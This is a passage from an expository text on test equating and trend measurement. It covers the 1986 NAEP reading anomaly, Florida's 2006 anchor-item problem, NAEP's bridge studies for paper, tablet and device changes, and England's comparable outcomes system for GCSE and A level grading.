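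## The 1986 NAEP reading anomaly: the same questions in a different setting

Each link in the SAT's chain relied on anchor items being equally hard both times, so that any change in the answers came from the candidates. NAEP made the same assumption when it compared its 1984 and 1986 reading assessments. The 1986 assessment repeated questions from 1984 but changed much of what surrounded them, and the results suggested that many American children had become much worse readers in two years. NAEP's staff did not believe this, but took until 1990 to publish a reasonably convincing explanation.

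### A fall too large to believe

ETS ran NAEP, which tested national samples of 9-, 13- and 17-year-olds. Its technical report, *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988), reports that reading performance appeared to have dropped substantially among 9- and 17-year-olds, while 13-year-olds had improved slightly.

Archie Lapointe, NAEP's executive director, called the drops "unbelievable" and argued in an interview for *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) that everyone would already have noticed a real decline of that size. Scores in the other subjects looked normal, which makes an unusually weak sample less likely, since weaker pupils would probably have done worse in mathematics and science too. Staff also checked with test publishers and state officials, whose reading scores had not fallen in the same way. Lapointe saw the normal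 results for 13-year-olds as another sign of faulty data. I find this less persuasive, because a real decline can affect some ages more than others, but it is hard to think of a cause that would affect 9- and 17-year-olds within two years and spare 13-year-olds.

NAEP planned to publish a report on reading trends in September 1987 but held it back. When it released the 1986 results in 1988, it did not compare them with earlier years. *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990) reports that NAEP also left the 1986 results out of its next trend report, in January 1990.

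NAEP investigated because the drop was so large. If the same fault had lowered scores by only two points on the 500-point scale, the decline would have looked ordinary, and NAEP would probably have published it.

### What had changed around the questions

*The 1986 NAEP Design* (Messick, 1985) set out the planned changes before the assessment. NAEP would define age eligibility differently, test all three age groups in one spring period instead of at three points in the school year, and cover four subjects, including reading, mathematics and science. The final programme also covered American history and literature. The repeated reading questions therefore appeared in a different context. *Effects of Item Order and Context on Estimation of NAEP Reading Proficiency* (Zwick, 1991) later examined how the order and surroundings of questions affect the results.

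A panel of 15 outside experts, appointed by the Education Department and chaired by Edward Haertel of Stanford University, identified two more changes. Testing took place 22 days earlier than in 1984, and pupils had to answer more background questions (Rothman, 1988, *NAEP’s ‘Anomaly’ Blamed on Changes In Test’s Design*).

Changes like these can lower scores without any change in reading ability. A pupil who has just worked through a set of mathematics questions may be tired, and a slow reader may never reach a question that was moved to the end of a timed section. The earlier date probably mattered less. If pupils gain about 12 points a year, testing them 22 days earlier would lower scores by only about 0.7 points.

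### Narrowing down the cause

ETS first looked for mistakes, and Beaton and colleagues ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control "beyond any reasonable doubt". Lapointe's staff had also considered the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, which happened on a day of testing and might have upset some pupils, but they found no support for that explanation.

The remaining possible explanation was the changes in the assessment itself. Beaton and colleagues could not estimate their effect from the existing data, because the 1984 pupils had taken only the old version and the 1986 pupils only the new one.

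NAEP therefore ran an experiment in 1988, a bridge study of the 1984 and 1986 versions. Some invented averages show how this separates a harder test from weaker readers:

| Year | 1984 version | 1986 version |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 250 | – |
| 1986 | – | 240 |
| 1988 | 251 | 243 |

The two 1988 groups are equally able, so the difference between the test versions explains the 8-point gap in their scores. Adding 8 points to the 1986 average gives 248 on the old version. The apparent 10-point drop is then a 2-point drop, followed by a 3-point rise.

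This correction assumes that the change of version had the same effect in 1986 as in 1988. It cannot remove the effect of a one-off event such as the Challenger explosion, because the 1988 pupils did not experience it during their test. It also adds sampling error, because the corrected change depends on four averages instead of two. If each average has a standard error of 1 point, the corrected change has a standard error of 2 points, so a drop of 2 points could easily be due to chance.

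The actual experiment gave similar results. In *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*, Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) concluded that reading had declined slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986 and returned to its 1984 level by 1988. They attributed the steep drops mainly to the change in the questions' context. However, they described the results as "not fully understood", and NAEP still did not report the 1986 figures.

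The results for 13-year-olds are puzzling. The first analysis showed their scores rising slightly, and the corrected one showed them falling slightly. If both estimates are right, the new version made the test a little easier for 13-year-olds but much harder for the other two groups. Sampling error may explain the difference, but it is not obvious why tiredness or time pressure alone would lower scores only in the youngest and oldest groups.

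### The panel's conclusion and Chall's dissent

In June 1988, before the results of the experiment were available, most members of Haertel's panel agreed with ETS that the drop did not reflect a real decline in achievement. They also noticed that the gap between weak and strong pupils was much wider in 1986 than in 1984, and suggested that the changes in the test had mainly hurt weaker pupils. If so, adding the same number of points to everyone's score would not have corrected the results.

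The panel also thought the 1984 results might have been unusually high. School reforms in 1983 had introduced stricter graduation requirements, which may have caused more weak students to drop out and so raised the average of the 17-year-olds who remained. This effect would probably have been small. If an extra 2% of students had left who would have scored 40 points below those who stayed, the average would have risen by 0.8 points. The effect also could not explain the drop among 9-year-olds.

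One panel member, Jeanne Chall, who directed Harvard's reading laboratory, argued that the declines were real. She attributed them to changes in teaching, such as a move away from phonics in the early grades, which might have especially harmed weaker 9-year-olds. This would also explain the wider gap between weak and strong pupils. Haertel replied that "changes in curriculum just don't happen that fast".

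The later evidence mostly supports Haertel. A change in early teaching would take years to reach 17-year-olds, and its effects would probably not have disappeared by 1988. But Chall was probably partly right. The experiment left a slight decline unexplained at every age, and Education Week reported in March 1990 that 9-year-olds' reading had worsened in the early 1980s and had not recovered by 1988. Her explanation fits that slower decline better than it fits a sudden drop between two assessments.

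### Why context matters for anchor items

NAEP's *Context Effects* explains that item response theory models assume the chance of a correct answer does not depend on a question's position, the questions around it, or timing. No real test fully meets this assumption, so the violations need to be small compared with the differences the programme wants to measure.

In the Rasch model, a change of setting adds one more term:

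*log-odds of a correct answer = ability − difficulty − effect of the setting*

Suppose 60% of pupils at a given ability level answered an anchor item correctly in the first year. In the second year, the item appears in a new position that makes it 0.2 logits harder, so only 55% of equally able pupils answer it correctly. A psychometrician who assumes the item's difficulty has not changed will conclude that the second group is 0.2 logits less able. If every anchor item has become harder by the same amount, testing more pupils or comparing the anchor items with one another will not reveal the error, just as comparing raters cannot reveal a drift they all share.

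Context effects matter much more for national trends, where even a change of a few points is newsworthy, than when a programme only compares pupils who took the same booklet. Those pupils all faced the same conditions, although some may still cope better than others.

The effects of question order are not always large. *A Comparison of the Effects of Random Versus Fixed Order* describes an experiment at a Marine base in California that randomly assigned classes to take a computer-based test with the questions in either random or fixed order. The order made at most a very small difference. This result is more reassuring about total scores than about anchor items, because random ordering moves some questions earlier and others later, so any gains and losses can cancel in the total. That cannot happen if a programme moves all its anchor items in the same direction.

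### Florida's third-graders in 2006

Florida had this problem with its third-grade reading test in 2006. The share of pupils at or above the proficient level rose gradually from 57% in 2001 to 67% in 2005, jumped to 75% in 2006 and fell to 69% in 2007. Some schools used the results to decide which pupils could move up a grade, and the state asked the Buros testing centre at the University of Nebraska to investigate.

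Florida used about 30 test forms a year, with the same 45 scored reading questions on each. Four of the forms also carried a passage from an earlier year, with about seven anchor items that did not count towards pupils' scores. Geisinger, Foley and colleagues (2007) found in *Report on the 2006 and 2007 Florida Comprehensive Assessment Test Grade 3* that the 2006 anchor items came an average of 19.4 places earlier in the test than when they were last used. The 2007 anchor items came only 4.6 places earlier on average.

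Anchor items that had moved closer to the beginning tended to become easier. Across both years, the correlation between change in position and change in percentage correct was −0.576, so position accounted for about a third of the variation in that change between items. Because pupils did better on the anchor items, the equating overestimated the 2006 pupils' reading ability. It therefore overestimated the difficulty of the 45 scored questions and gave too high a score for the same answers.

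A small effect on the anchor items can produce a large change in the proficiency rate. Suppose reading ability follows a normal curve and 67% of pupils are proficient. An equating error that raises everyone's score by 0.2 standard deviations would increase that figure to about 74%. On a typical question that two-thirds of pupils answer correctly, the same rise in ability would add only about 4 percentage points to the share of correct answers. The new positions could therefore explain most of the jump if they made the anchor items about 4 points easier.

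Chance is a serious alternative explanation, because only about 5% of pupils took the anchor items. Geisinger and colleagues simulated the equating 100 times with a true improvement of 2 percentage points, and the estimated improvement had a standard deviation of 4.3 points. The estimate exceeded 8 points in 11% of the simulations, and the proficiency rate appeared to fall in 28%. On these figures, a jump like Florida's would not be very unusual even if no anchor item had moved.

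The simulation may exaggerate the role of chance. From 2001 to 2005, the annual increases were 3, 3, 3 and 1 points, and random errors as large as the simulated ones would seldom produce such steady results. But Florida counted its anchor items towards pupils' scores until about 2004, so its earlier equatings may have been more precise. The relationship between position and difficulty is stronger evidence, because it shows a specific way the error could have arisen. I agree with Geisinger and colleagues that the position of the anchor items is the most likely main cause. In their summary they say that their report should end the discussion, but their conclusions allow that random error could explain some or all of the change.

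They advised against rescoring the 2006 test, because no formula could reliably correct for the new positions. For later years, they recommended strict rules on where anchor items go. Another state let an item move by at most ten places a year, but it could still move 30 places in three years. If anchor items always kept the same positions, teachers would soon learn which questions they were and might prepare pupils for them.

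### The cost of never changing the measure

The 1990 NAEP report ended with the rule "When measuring change, do not change the measure." It also recommended that NAEP use new questions for long-term trends only after they had appeared in two consecutive assessments. By then, NAEP's contract required extensive field tests of any new design. Lapointe accepted that this would slow improvements to the test.

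The rule has a larger drawback when a programme keeps the same test for decades, because schools change what they teach and an old test will not cover the new material. NAEP dealt with this by running two assessments, a long-term trend assessment to measure progress over time and a main assessment that could adopt new content and methods. According to *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*, the reading anomaly was one of the problems that led to the split. The country then had to pay for both assessments, and the trend assessment, which had the longer record, was less up to date.

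The NAEP rule protects a trend from changes made by the testing programme, but not from changes in the outside world. Even if the questions and their setting stay the same, the questions' difficulty can change as vocabulary dates, as may have happened with the old SAT forms.

NAEP eventually had to change its trend assessment too. By 2004 it no longer needed the science and writing questions in the trend booklets, but they were mixed in with the other questions. Removing them would change the setting of the questions that remained, much as the new booklets had in 1986. This time, NCES ran a bridge study comparing the old and modified versions as part of the change.

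## Bridge studies: carrying a trend from paper to screen

NAEP ran the 1988 experiment two years after changing the test, too late to prevent the reading anomaly. In a planned bridge study, the testing program gives both the old and new versions in the year of the change, before anyone publishes a trend that spans the change. NAEP has used this design for changes much larger than a new booklet, including the move from paper to tablets in 2017.

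### Matching two distributions

The programme randomly assigns some pupils to the old version and the rest to the new one. It needs two groups because pupils who have just answered the questions on paper can't come to them fresh on a tablet, whereas two AI judges could simply score the same essays. Suppose the results are:

| Version | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Old, on paper | 240 | 35 |
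| New, on tablet | 236 | 36 |

The groups are about equally able, so the tablet version must be about 4 points harder. It also spreads pupils out slightly more. Linear equating corrects for both differences:

*paper equivalent = 240 + (35 ÷ 36) × (tablet score − 236)*

A tablet score of 236 becomes 240, a score of 200 becomes 205, and a score of 272 becomes 275. From then on the programme can give the tablet version alone. If the average tablet score rises to 239 at the next assessment, the paper equivalent is about 242.9, and the programme reports a gain of 2.9 points.

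In the year of the change, however, the conversion sets the tablet group's average equal to the paper group's. If the paper average was 242 two years earlier and is 240 in that year, the programme reports a fall of 2 points, based entirely on the paper group. Testing more pupils on tablets would not make the national trend for that year more precise.

Random assignment justifies the first assumption, that the groups are equivalent. The programme must also assume that both versions measure the same skill and that one conversion works for every kind of pupil. Suppose that half the pupils type well and lose 1 point on a tablet, while the other half type badly and lose 7. The average loss is 4, so the conversion adds about 4 points to everybody's score. Good typists' scores end up 3 points too high and poor typists' scores 3 points too low, although the national average is right. If good typists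 later make up 70% of pupils, the average loss falls to 2.8 points, and the programme reports a gain of 1.2 points caused only by better typing.

### NAEP's move to tablets in 2017

In 2017 NAEP gave its mathematics and reading tests for grades 4 and 8 mainly on tablets. For each subject and grade, roughly 150,000 pupils took the test on tablets and 40,000 on paper, according to a letter from NCES (2018) to Louisiana's school superintendent. Each state's share was about 2,200 pupils on tablets and 500 on paper.

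NAEP brought its own tablets and network into schools and ran both the paper and tablet versions in each school with at least 21 pupils, according to NCES's *About the NAEP Mathematics Assessment*. The two groups of pupils in these schools therefore had much the same teachers and schooling. Smaller schools used only one version.

For mathematics, staff adapted about two-thirds of the 2015 questions to fit a tablet screen and left the mathematical content alone. Even so, pupils did worse on the adapted questions. NCES's *2019 NAEP Transition to DBA and Mode Evaluation* reports the same thing for grade 12, which moved to digitally based assessment, or DBA, two years later. The table shows how far average scores on the questions were lower on tablets, in percentage points:

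| | Mathematics | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 4, 2017 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| Grade 8, 2017 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Grade 12, 2019 | 2.6 | 1.9 |

These are *mode effects*, differences caused by the medium of the test. Massachusetts had similar trouble when it gave the same state exam on paper and online for two years. In *Is the Pen Mightier Than the Keyboard?*, Backes and Cowan (2018) found mode effects there of about 0.10 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.20 in English. On a scale with a standard deviation of 35, those effects would be about 3.5 and 7 points.

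If NAEP had used the adapted questions as anchor items, it would have mistaken the effect of the tablet for a decline in reading, the same kind of error as in 1986. Instead, it joined the scales in two steps:

1. Staff linked the 2017 paper results to the 2015 paper results through the questions that both years had in common.
2. They then aligned the 2017 tablet results with the 2017 paper results, relying on the random equivalence of the two groups.

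The second step adds some error, which NCES included in the published standard errors. This error was small for the country as a whole. If the pupils had been a simple random sample with a standard deviation of 35, the national link would have had a standard error of about 0.2 points.

### Did one conversion fit everyone?

NCES next looked for groups and states where the tablet and paper averages still differed after the national conversion. Among national groups, the only statistically significant difference was in mathematics, for fourth-graders with disabilities.

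Some of the smaller differences could still matter, because many people use NAEP to see whether the score gap between white and Black pupils is closing. In eighth-grade reading, white pupils averaged 1.4 points lower on tablets than on paper, and Black pupils averaged 1.5 points higher. Neither difference was significant on its own, but together they made the gap 2.9 points narrower on tablets.

NCES also made 208 comparisons at the state level, covering 52 states and other jurisdictions in two subjects and two grades. It found 21 significant differences, but only two remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. NCES concluded that the variation was largely what sampling error would produce and kept the state trends.

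Chance would produce about 10 significant results in 208 tests, so finding 21 suggests that some states had their own mode effects. These effects were probably small, because state effects with a standard deviation of about one point would produce roughly 20 significant results. This assumes 500 pupils on paper and 2,200 on tablets in each state, which gives one state's difference a standard error of about 1.7 points.

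Because of the same standard error, the check could easily miss a larger effect in a particular state. A real difference of 3 points would reach significance only about 40% of the time. *The 2017 NAEP Results* (Bjorklund-Young and Steiner, 2018) gives Louisiana as an example. The state's fourth-grade reading average had fallen since 2015 by a significant 4.6 points on tablets, but by a nonsignificant 1.6 points on paper. NAEP reported the larger fall. The 3-point difference between the two figures was not significant, so this result was not among NCES's 21.

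In 13 of the 21 significant cases, both versions led to the same conclusion about the state's trend. In the other eight, all but one state had a better trend on tablets. Louisiana's experience therefore does not show that tablets generally made states look worse.

NCES could have given each state its own conversion, but that would usually have increased the error, replacing a bias of about one point in a typical state with a random error of about 1.7 points. A conversion for a group of similar states would have been more precise, and Bjorklund-Young and Steiner identified a group that might have needed one. In 11 states, most elementary pupils had taken only paper state tests in 2016. Only one of these states improved in fourth-grade reading between 2015 and 2017, compared with 48% of the states that already tested online. On average, the change in scores was about 2 points lower in the paper-testing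 states in reading and 1.6 points lower in mathematics. These differences remained after Bjorklund-Young and Steiner allowed for poverty and several other state characteristics, but were weaker and less consistent in grade 8.

States that kept paper tests may have differed in other ways, so this comparison can't show that unfamiliarity with screens was the cause. The paper sample could provide a better test. With about 500 paper pupils in each of the 11 states, the difference between their mode effect and that of the other states would have a standard error of around 0.6 points, small enough to detect a 2-point difference. Bjorklund-Young and Steiner asked NCES to publish the paper results for every state.

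The grade 12 study had similar difficulty with small groups. After the conversion, English learners averaged 4.6 points lower on tablets in reading, with a standard error of 2.1. NCES did not count this as significant, although the difference is 2.2 standard errors, above the usual threshold of about 2. The true difference could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to nearly 9 points. NCES's statement that it found little evidence of disadvantage is fair, but it doesn't show that the disadvantage for this group was small.

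### What the 2004 bridge could show

In the 2004 long-term trend bridge, staff removed science and writing questions, replaced dated reading passages, dropped "I don't know" as an answer in mathematics, and stopped using a tape that had paced pupils through the mathematics questions, according to NCES's *Comparison of Bridge and Modified Assessments*. For the first time in this assessment, pupils with disabilities and English learners could have accommodations, such as extra time.

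About 14,000 pupils per subject took the old version, and another 24,000 took the modified reading test and 22,000 the modified mathematics test. Statisticians set aside the pupils with accommodations, made the two versions' averages equal for everybody else, and then put those pupils back. The modified version's averages were then 2 or 3 points lower at every age in both subjects, but only the 3-point difference in reading at age 9 was significant.

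NCES concluded that the changes had minimal effect on scores. The comparison of averages can't support this conclusion, because the conversion had already removed any average effect of the new questions and procedures. The remaining difference came mainly from testing more pupils. If 8% of 9-year-olds had accommodations and scored 37 points below the rest, including them would lower the average by 3 points.

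Comparisons between groups are more informative, because making the overall averages equal does not make them equal for each group. At age 9, boys averaged 4 points lower on the modified version in both subjects, while girls showed no significant difference. This may be because more boys had accommodations. NCES found few other differences and continued the trend. It compared scores on the old version with those from 1999 and used scores on the modified version as the starting point for later years, so readers did not have to interpret the drop from 219 to 216 in age 9 reading as a decline.

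The long-term trend assessment is still on paper. Chalkbeat's *New NAEP scores offer optimism for younger students* reports that about 31,000 pupils aged 9 and 13 took it in 2024–25, and that the 13-year-olds read about as well as those of 50 years earlier. Staying on paper avoids a sudden mode effect, but the former NCES commissioner Jack Buckley told Education Week (2018) that "at some point, paper and pencil become archaic." Children who do most of their schoolwork on screens may find a paper test less familiar than earlier children did, which would slowly introduce a mode effect in the other direction.

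### Why the writing trend broke

Changing the medium is a bigger problem for a writing test, because typing is part of the task. In 2011, NAEP moved its writing assessment for grades 8 and 12 to laptops. It also adopted a new framework, the document that defines what the test covers. The new framework specified word-processing software with commonly available tools. Education Week explained that NAEP began a new trend line because the medium and the framework changed at once. Grisham and Castek (2012) add that the new assessment had its own scale and achievement levels.

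A bridge study could have measured how differently pupils scored on the two versions, but the versions would still have tested different skills. A pupil who can move a paragraph after writing it is doing a somewhat different task from one who has to plan the whole essay in advance, and the new framework defined the skill to be measured as writing with such editing tools.

The next assessment, in 2017, kept the framework but changed the device. About 23,900 fourth-graders and 23,200 eighth-graders wrote on tablets with attached keyboards. NCES planned to publish the results in late 2018 but later decided not to report them because of "potentially confounding factors".

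NCES's *2017 Writing* describes the warning signs. The tablets used in 2017 ran different software from the 2011 laptops. Eighth-graders who used the tablets did worse than both the 2011 laptop group and a group that NCES tested on laptops in 2017. Grade 4 had no earlier digital assessment for comparison, so the warning signs there were pupils' typing speed, the length of their answers and how familiar they said they were with the devices.

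If NCES assigned the 2017 eighth-graders to devices at random, a difference in writing skill can't explain why the tablet group did worse. The keyboard, the software or some other testing condition would have to be responsible. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences also says the preliminary results suggest a device effect, but NCES said the study alone could not determine whether the device fully explained the lower scores or whether pupils' writing skills had also changed.

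Adding the same number of points to every tablet score would not have solved the problem. If an awkward keyboard halves the length of one good writer's essay and hardly affects another's, their scores need different corrections, but the scores don't show which writer had trouble. Typing speed might help identify such writers, but correcting for it would also change what the test measures, since the framework is about writing on a computer.

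### New devices and frameworks, 2024 to 2026

NAEP had been using Microsoft Surface Pro tablets. In 2024 it moved to new testing software, eNAEP, and began using Chromebooks as well. The Chromebooks had slightly smaller, wider screens and no stylus, according to NCES's *2024 NAEP Digital Device Bridge Study for Mathematics and Reading*. The two devices were similar enough that staff planned to link the 2024 results to earlier years in the usual way, through anchor items, and to use a bridge study to check for differences between the devices.

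NCES's *2024 NAEP Digital Device Bridge Study for Science at Grade 8* explains that staff divided pupils within schools between Surface Pros (the old device) and Chromebooks in a ratio of 13 to 12. This was a useful precaution because NAEP could have continued the trend with the Surface Pro group alone if scores on the two devices had not been comparable.

In 2026 NAEP made two larger changes together. It let most schools use their own computers, and it moved the mathematics and reading tests for grades 4 and 8 to new frameworks. *National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) 2026* (NCES, 2025) describes how NCES prepared for the change of device with a study in 2024 and a field test in 2025. NCES also planned to assign NAEP's own devices to a sample of schools, even if their computers met the requirements, to compare the two arrangements.

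Assigning whole schools gives a less precise comparison than dividing pupils within each school. If each school tests 25 pupils and differences between schools account for a fifth of the variation in scores, the standard error of an average is about 2.4 times what it would be for the same number of independently chosen pupils. Analysts also have to compare schools of the same kind. Schools with computers too old for the test must use NAEP's devices, so comparing all the schools on NAEP devices with all those using their own would bias the results.

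Even a precise device comparison would not show the effect of the new frameworks, because both groups of schools take the new tests. Linking the results to 2024 also requires enough questions from the old tests and evidence that the old and new frameworks cover nearly the same skills. Testing ended on March 20, 2026. By May, scoring was nearly complete, and the analysis was to include the device bridge studies, according to the minutes of the National Assessment Governing Board (2026).

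### When to end a trend

A programme expected to report trends has a strong reason to find its bridge adequate. Reardon, Ho and Min (2026) describe breaks in trend as common in American state tests but "rare and avoided" in NAEP. NCES cited its legal duty to report trends as one reason for maintaining them in 2017, and then treated the lack of significant differences as support for doing so. A better check would estimate how large an undetected difference could be and compare that with the changes people want to measure. By this standard, the national link in 2017 was very good, but a 3-point change in one state's average deserved little confidence. A programme in this position can continue its national trend while ending, or at least suspending, the trends for smaller groups.

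A programme should end the whole trend when it deliberately starts to measure a different skill, as NAEP did with writing in 2011. It should also end the trend when the new version affects some pupils much more than others and nobody can measure the difference, because later changes in the mix of pupils would then look like progress or decline. Finally, it should end the trend when it has neither an old version to give alongside the new one nor good anchor items, because it then has no basis for converting scores.

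It helps to decide in advance what would count as a failed bridge, and to test enough pupils on the old version to report their results separately, as NAEP did in science in 2024. Otherwise a failure can leave a programme with nothing to publish. NAEP's writing scale began in 2011 and still has only one year of published results, so it has never shown whether American pupils' writing is getting better or worse.

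## Comparable outcomes in England: holding grades steady by statistics

England's main school exams carry over very little from one year to the next, whereas the American programmes described so far all reuse questions, essays or an old version of the test. Pupils take GCSEs at 16, and many go on to A levels at 18. In summer 2025 more than 1.3 million students received about 6.5 million results, according to Ofqual, the exams regulator. Several exam boards write new papers each year and publish them after use, and teachers then set them as practice. Any repeated question would be familiar to some pupils and new to others, so the boards can't readily use anchor items. In 2025, Pearson even replaced its second A level mathematics paper before the exam because of concerns that the original version was too similar to an old paper.

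The boards instead set new grade boundaries every year, when marking is nearly complete. Under a policy called *comparable outcomes*, they start by assuming that if this year's pupils are as able as an earlier year's, about the same proportion should get each grade.

### Predicting the grades

For GCSEs, the usual evidence of ability comes from the key stage 2 tests, which pupils take at the end of primary school. Leader's *Making the grade* explains that the boards draw up a *reference matrix*, which shows what GCSE grades an earlier year's pupils got at each level of primary-school attainment. They then apply it to the current pupils. For A levels, the boards use GCSE results instead of the primary tests.

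A matrix with only two bands is enough to show the method:

| Primary-school attainment | Reached the grade last year | Share of pupils last year | Share of pupils this year |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| Low | 20% | 50% | 40% |

*last year's result = 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%*

*this year's prediction = 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20% = 44%*

The board then looks for the mark that produces this result. Suppose last year's boundary was 50 marks out of 80, and this year's marks are as follows:

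| Possible boundary | Pupils who reach it |
|---|---|
| 50 | 49.1% |
| 51 | 47.4% |
| 52 | 45.7% |
| 53 | 44.1% |
| 54 | 42.4% |

The share of pupils with at least 50 marks has risen by 9.1 percentage points. Under the prediction, 4 of those points come from abler pupils and the rest from an easier paper, more lenient raters or different conditions. Raising the boundary to 53 removes the rest. The board gets the change in ability, one term of the sum in the first section, from outside the exam, so it doesn't have to measure the other three. Like equating with a multiple-choice anchor, this removes leniency that all the raters share, but not differences between them.

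Grades then depend on the prediction, which has at least one known flaw. Pupils of a given ability tend to do better in schools with high-attaining classmates, according to *The impact of the failure to account for KS2 cohort effects*. Predictions from individual primary results are therefore too low for an exam board with an unusually large share of such schools. If the board followed them exactly, its pupils would need to produce better work than other boards' pupils to get the same grade.

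### How much room examiners have

Senior examiners read pupils' work around the suggested boundary. In 2026 they had to consider whether its quality matched that of boundary work from summer 2025, according to Ofqual's *Reviewing GCSE, AS, A level and Level 3 Project outcome data* (2026). A board that thinks the quality differs should provide "compelling evidence", particularly if it has little technical evidence to support its view.

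The board must also explain any result that falls too far from the prediction. GCSE grades run from 9 down to 1, and Ofqual's *Summer 2026 data exchange procedures in England* (2026) sets these tolerances for most subjects at grades 7 and 4:

| Pupils covered by the prediction | Tolerance, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 500 or fewer | None applies |
| 501 to 1,000 | 3 either way |
| 1,001 to 3,000 | 2 either way |
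| 3,001 or more | 1 either way |

Small entries need wider limits because chance affects them more. In the two-band example, the standard error of this year's result would be about 1.7 points with 750 pupils and under 0.2 points with 100,000.

The limits also determine how much the examiners can decide. In the example, a tolerance of 3 points lets them choose a boundary of 52, 53 or 54, while a tolerance of 1 point leaves only 53. So in a large subject, the statistics practically fix the boundary unless the board is willing to defend an exception.

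In 2015, exam boards made 51 of 743 GCSE, AS and A level awards outside the tolerances, and Ofqual accepted all 51, according to its *Inter-board comparability summer report 2015*. This supports Ofqual's claim that predictions are not binding, but it doesn't show how often examiners would have preferred a different boundary and decided it wasn't worth arguing for.

A tolerance of 1 point could let grades drift if each year's predictions were based on the previous year's results. Boards that exceeded their predictions by 1 point every year would add 10 points in a decade while staying within the tolerance. Keeping the same reference year prevents this, just as rescoring first-year essays every year stops rescoring errors from building up. GCSE predictions in 2025 and 2026 used 2024 as the reference year, and A level predictions for 2026 used 2023.

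Ofqual can also use the tolerances to move grades deliberately. In 2026 it made them one-sided at grade A for A level biology, chemistry, physics, French, German and Spanish. A large board could exceed the prediction by up to one percentage point, but had to explain any shortfall.

### Rising grades and the 2012 dispute

In 1988, the first year of GCSE results, about 42% of entries got a C or better. The share reached nearly 70% in 2011, an average rise of about 1.2 percentage points a year, and A level grades also rose for decades. Better teaching could explain the rise, but so could examiners giving borderline work the benefit of the doubt each year.

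Ofqual and the exam boards adopted comparable outcomes for A levels around 2010 and began applying it to GCSEs the following year. In 2012 the share of GCSE entries with a C or better fell for the first time, and a dispute broke out over English. The English GCSE was split into units, which pupils could take in January or June. On one paper from the AQA board, the mark needed for a C rose from 43 in January to 53 in June. Teachers had used the January boundary to judge what their pupils needed, and many of those pupils narrowly missed a C.

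Ofqual held that the January boundaries had been too generous and the June ones were right. Its head remarked that some candidates "got lucky". One MP called the comment outrageously flippant in a Commons debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 18th September 2012* (2012). Critics suspected that the June boundaries were unfairly harsh to make up for the mistake. This can happen when a statistical prediction covers a whole year group but the boards grade the pupils in stages. Suppose a fifth of pupils take a unit in January, and a generous boundary gives 10 percentage points too many of them the grade. To keep the year's total on target, the June boundary would have to give the grade to 2.5 percentage points too few of the remaining pupils.

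Pupils, schools and councils took Ofqual and two exam boards to court, and the High Court dismissed the case in February 2013. The judges accepted that some pupils had been treated unfairly, but blamed the structure of the qualification rather than any unlawful decision. The replacement GCSEs put the exams at the end of the course, so the boards now set all the grade boundaries for a year group together.

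### Why grades do not dip with a new exam

Pupils first took the new GCSEs in English and maths in 2017. Performance typically dips in the first year of a new exam, then recovers as teachers get to know it and build up a stock of past papers. Researchers call this the *sawtooth effect*, after the shape it makes on a graph as one exam replaces another.

Suppose 40% of pupils reached a grade under the old exam, but only 35% of an equally able group produce work of that quality in the first year of the new one. If examiners required the same quality, 5% of pupils would miss the grade because they took the exam in its first year. Under comparable outcomes, examiners lower the boundary so that 40% still get the grade, then raise it again as later pupils become familiar with the exam.

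For a few years, the grade therefore stops representing a fixed quality of work. That seems a reasonable trade-off, since universities and employers use grades to compare people from neighbouring year groups and can't adjust for a new exam themselves. Ofqual gives statistics extra weight when an exam is new. In 2026, when pupils first took new GCSEs in French, German and Spanish, Ofqual removed the usual tolerances. Boards had to explain any boundary at grades 9, 7 or 4 other than the one that came closest to the prediction.

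Once a new exam is in use, better teaching and greater familiarity with the exam both raise marks. Compensating for familiarity will therefore also cancel the gains from better teaching, unless there is other evidence to tell the two effects apart.

### The National Reference Test

The National Reference Test is meant to supply that evidence. Since 2017, a sample of pupils have taken a short test in English or maths a few months before their GCSEs. The test stays consistent from year to year and its questions are kept secret, so it can do for the national standard what anchor items do for an American test. Pearson's *Comparable Outcomes a Guide* (2017) conceded that exam boards had "limited evidence" of genuine improvement in teaching and learning, and described the new test as a way to detect such improvement.

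Ofqual said it would not use the results until 2019, because any earlier improvement was likely to be part of the sawtooth effect. In 2019 maths scores were significantly higher than in 2017, but Ofqual attributed this to the sawtooth effect too and did not adjust grades.

### Pandemic grades

When the government cancelled exams in 2020, Ofqual replaced them with a statistical model that combined teachers' rankings of their pupils with each school's past results. This was close to comparable outcomes without examiners, because there was no exam work to read. The model lowered about 39% of the A level grades that teachers in England had proposed. After protests, Ofqual withdrew the model within days and let pupils have the grades their teachers had proposed.

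Teachers set the grades again in 2021. Ofqual's head said these were "likely to give a much more accurate" picture of pupils' abilities than exams, a claim critics called embarrassing (Whittaker, *Ofqual chief criticised over 'embarrassing' claim teacher grades 'more accurate' than exams*). A teacher may well know more about a pupil after two years than an exam can show, but each school applied its own standard, and grades rose sharply. Across England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the share of GCSE entries at grade 7 (the old A) or above went from 20.8% in 2019 to 28.9% in 2021. Ofqual brought grades about halfway back in 2022 and returned to the earlier standard in 2023.

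Predictions still have to allow for those years. The 2026 A level predictions were based on pupils who took A levels in 2023 and whose teachers had set their GCSE grades in 2021. Most of the 2026 candidates had earned their GCSE grades in the normal exams of 2024, when a 7 was harder to get than in 2021. A board that treated the two sets of grades as equal would predict too few high A level grades. Comparing pupils' ranks within their own year would work better, although it assumes the two year groups were equally able.

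### Two years without primary-school results

Pupils who took GCSEs in 2025 and 2026 were due to sit their primary-school tests in 2020 and 2021, but the tests were cancelled in both years because of the pandemic. As HEAT's *Advance notice of changes to Key Stage 4 attainment track data* explains, neither group has standardised national results from primary school.

Shortly before the 2026 results, the research group FFT Education Datalab (2026) complained that what Ofqual had done about this in 2025 "remains a mystery". Ofqual's *Summer 2025 data exchange procedures in England* sets out the basic rule. Boards had to predict from "matched centres" (in practice, schools whose earlier results they could use) and from the results of 16-year-olds in 2024. Ofqual kept the same rule and reference year for 2026.

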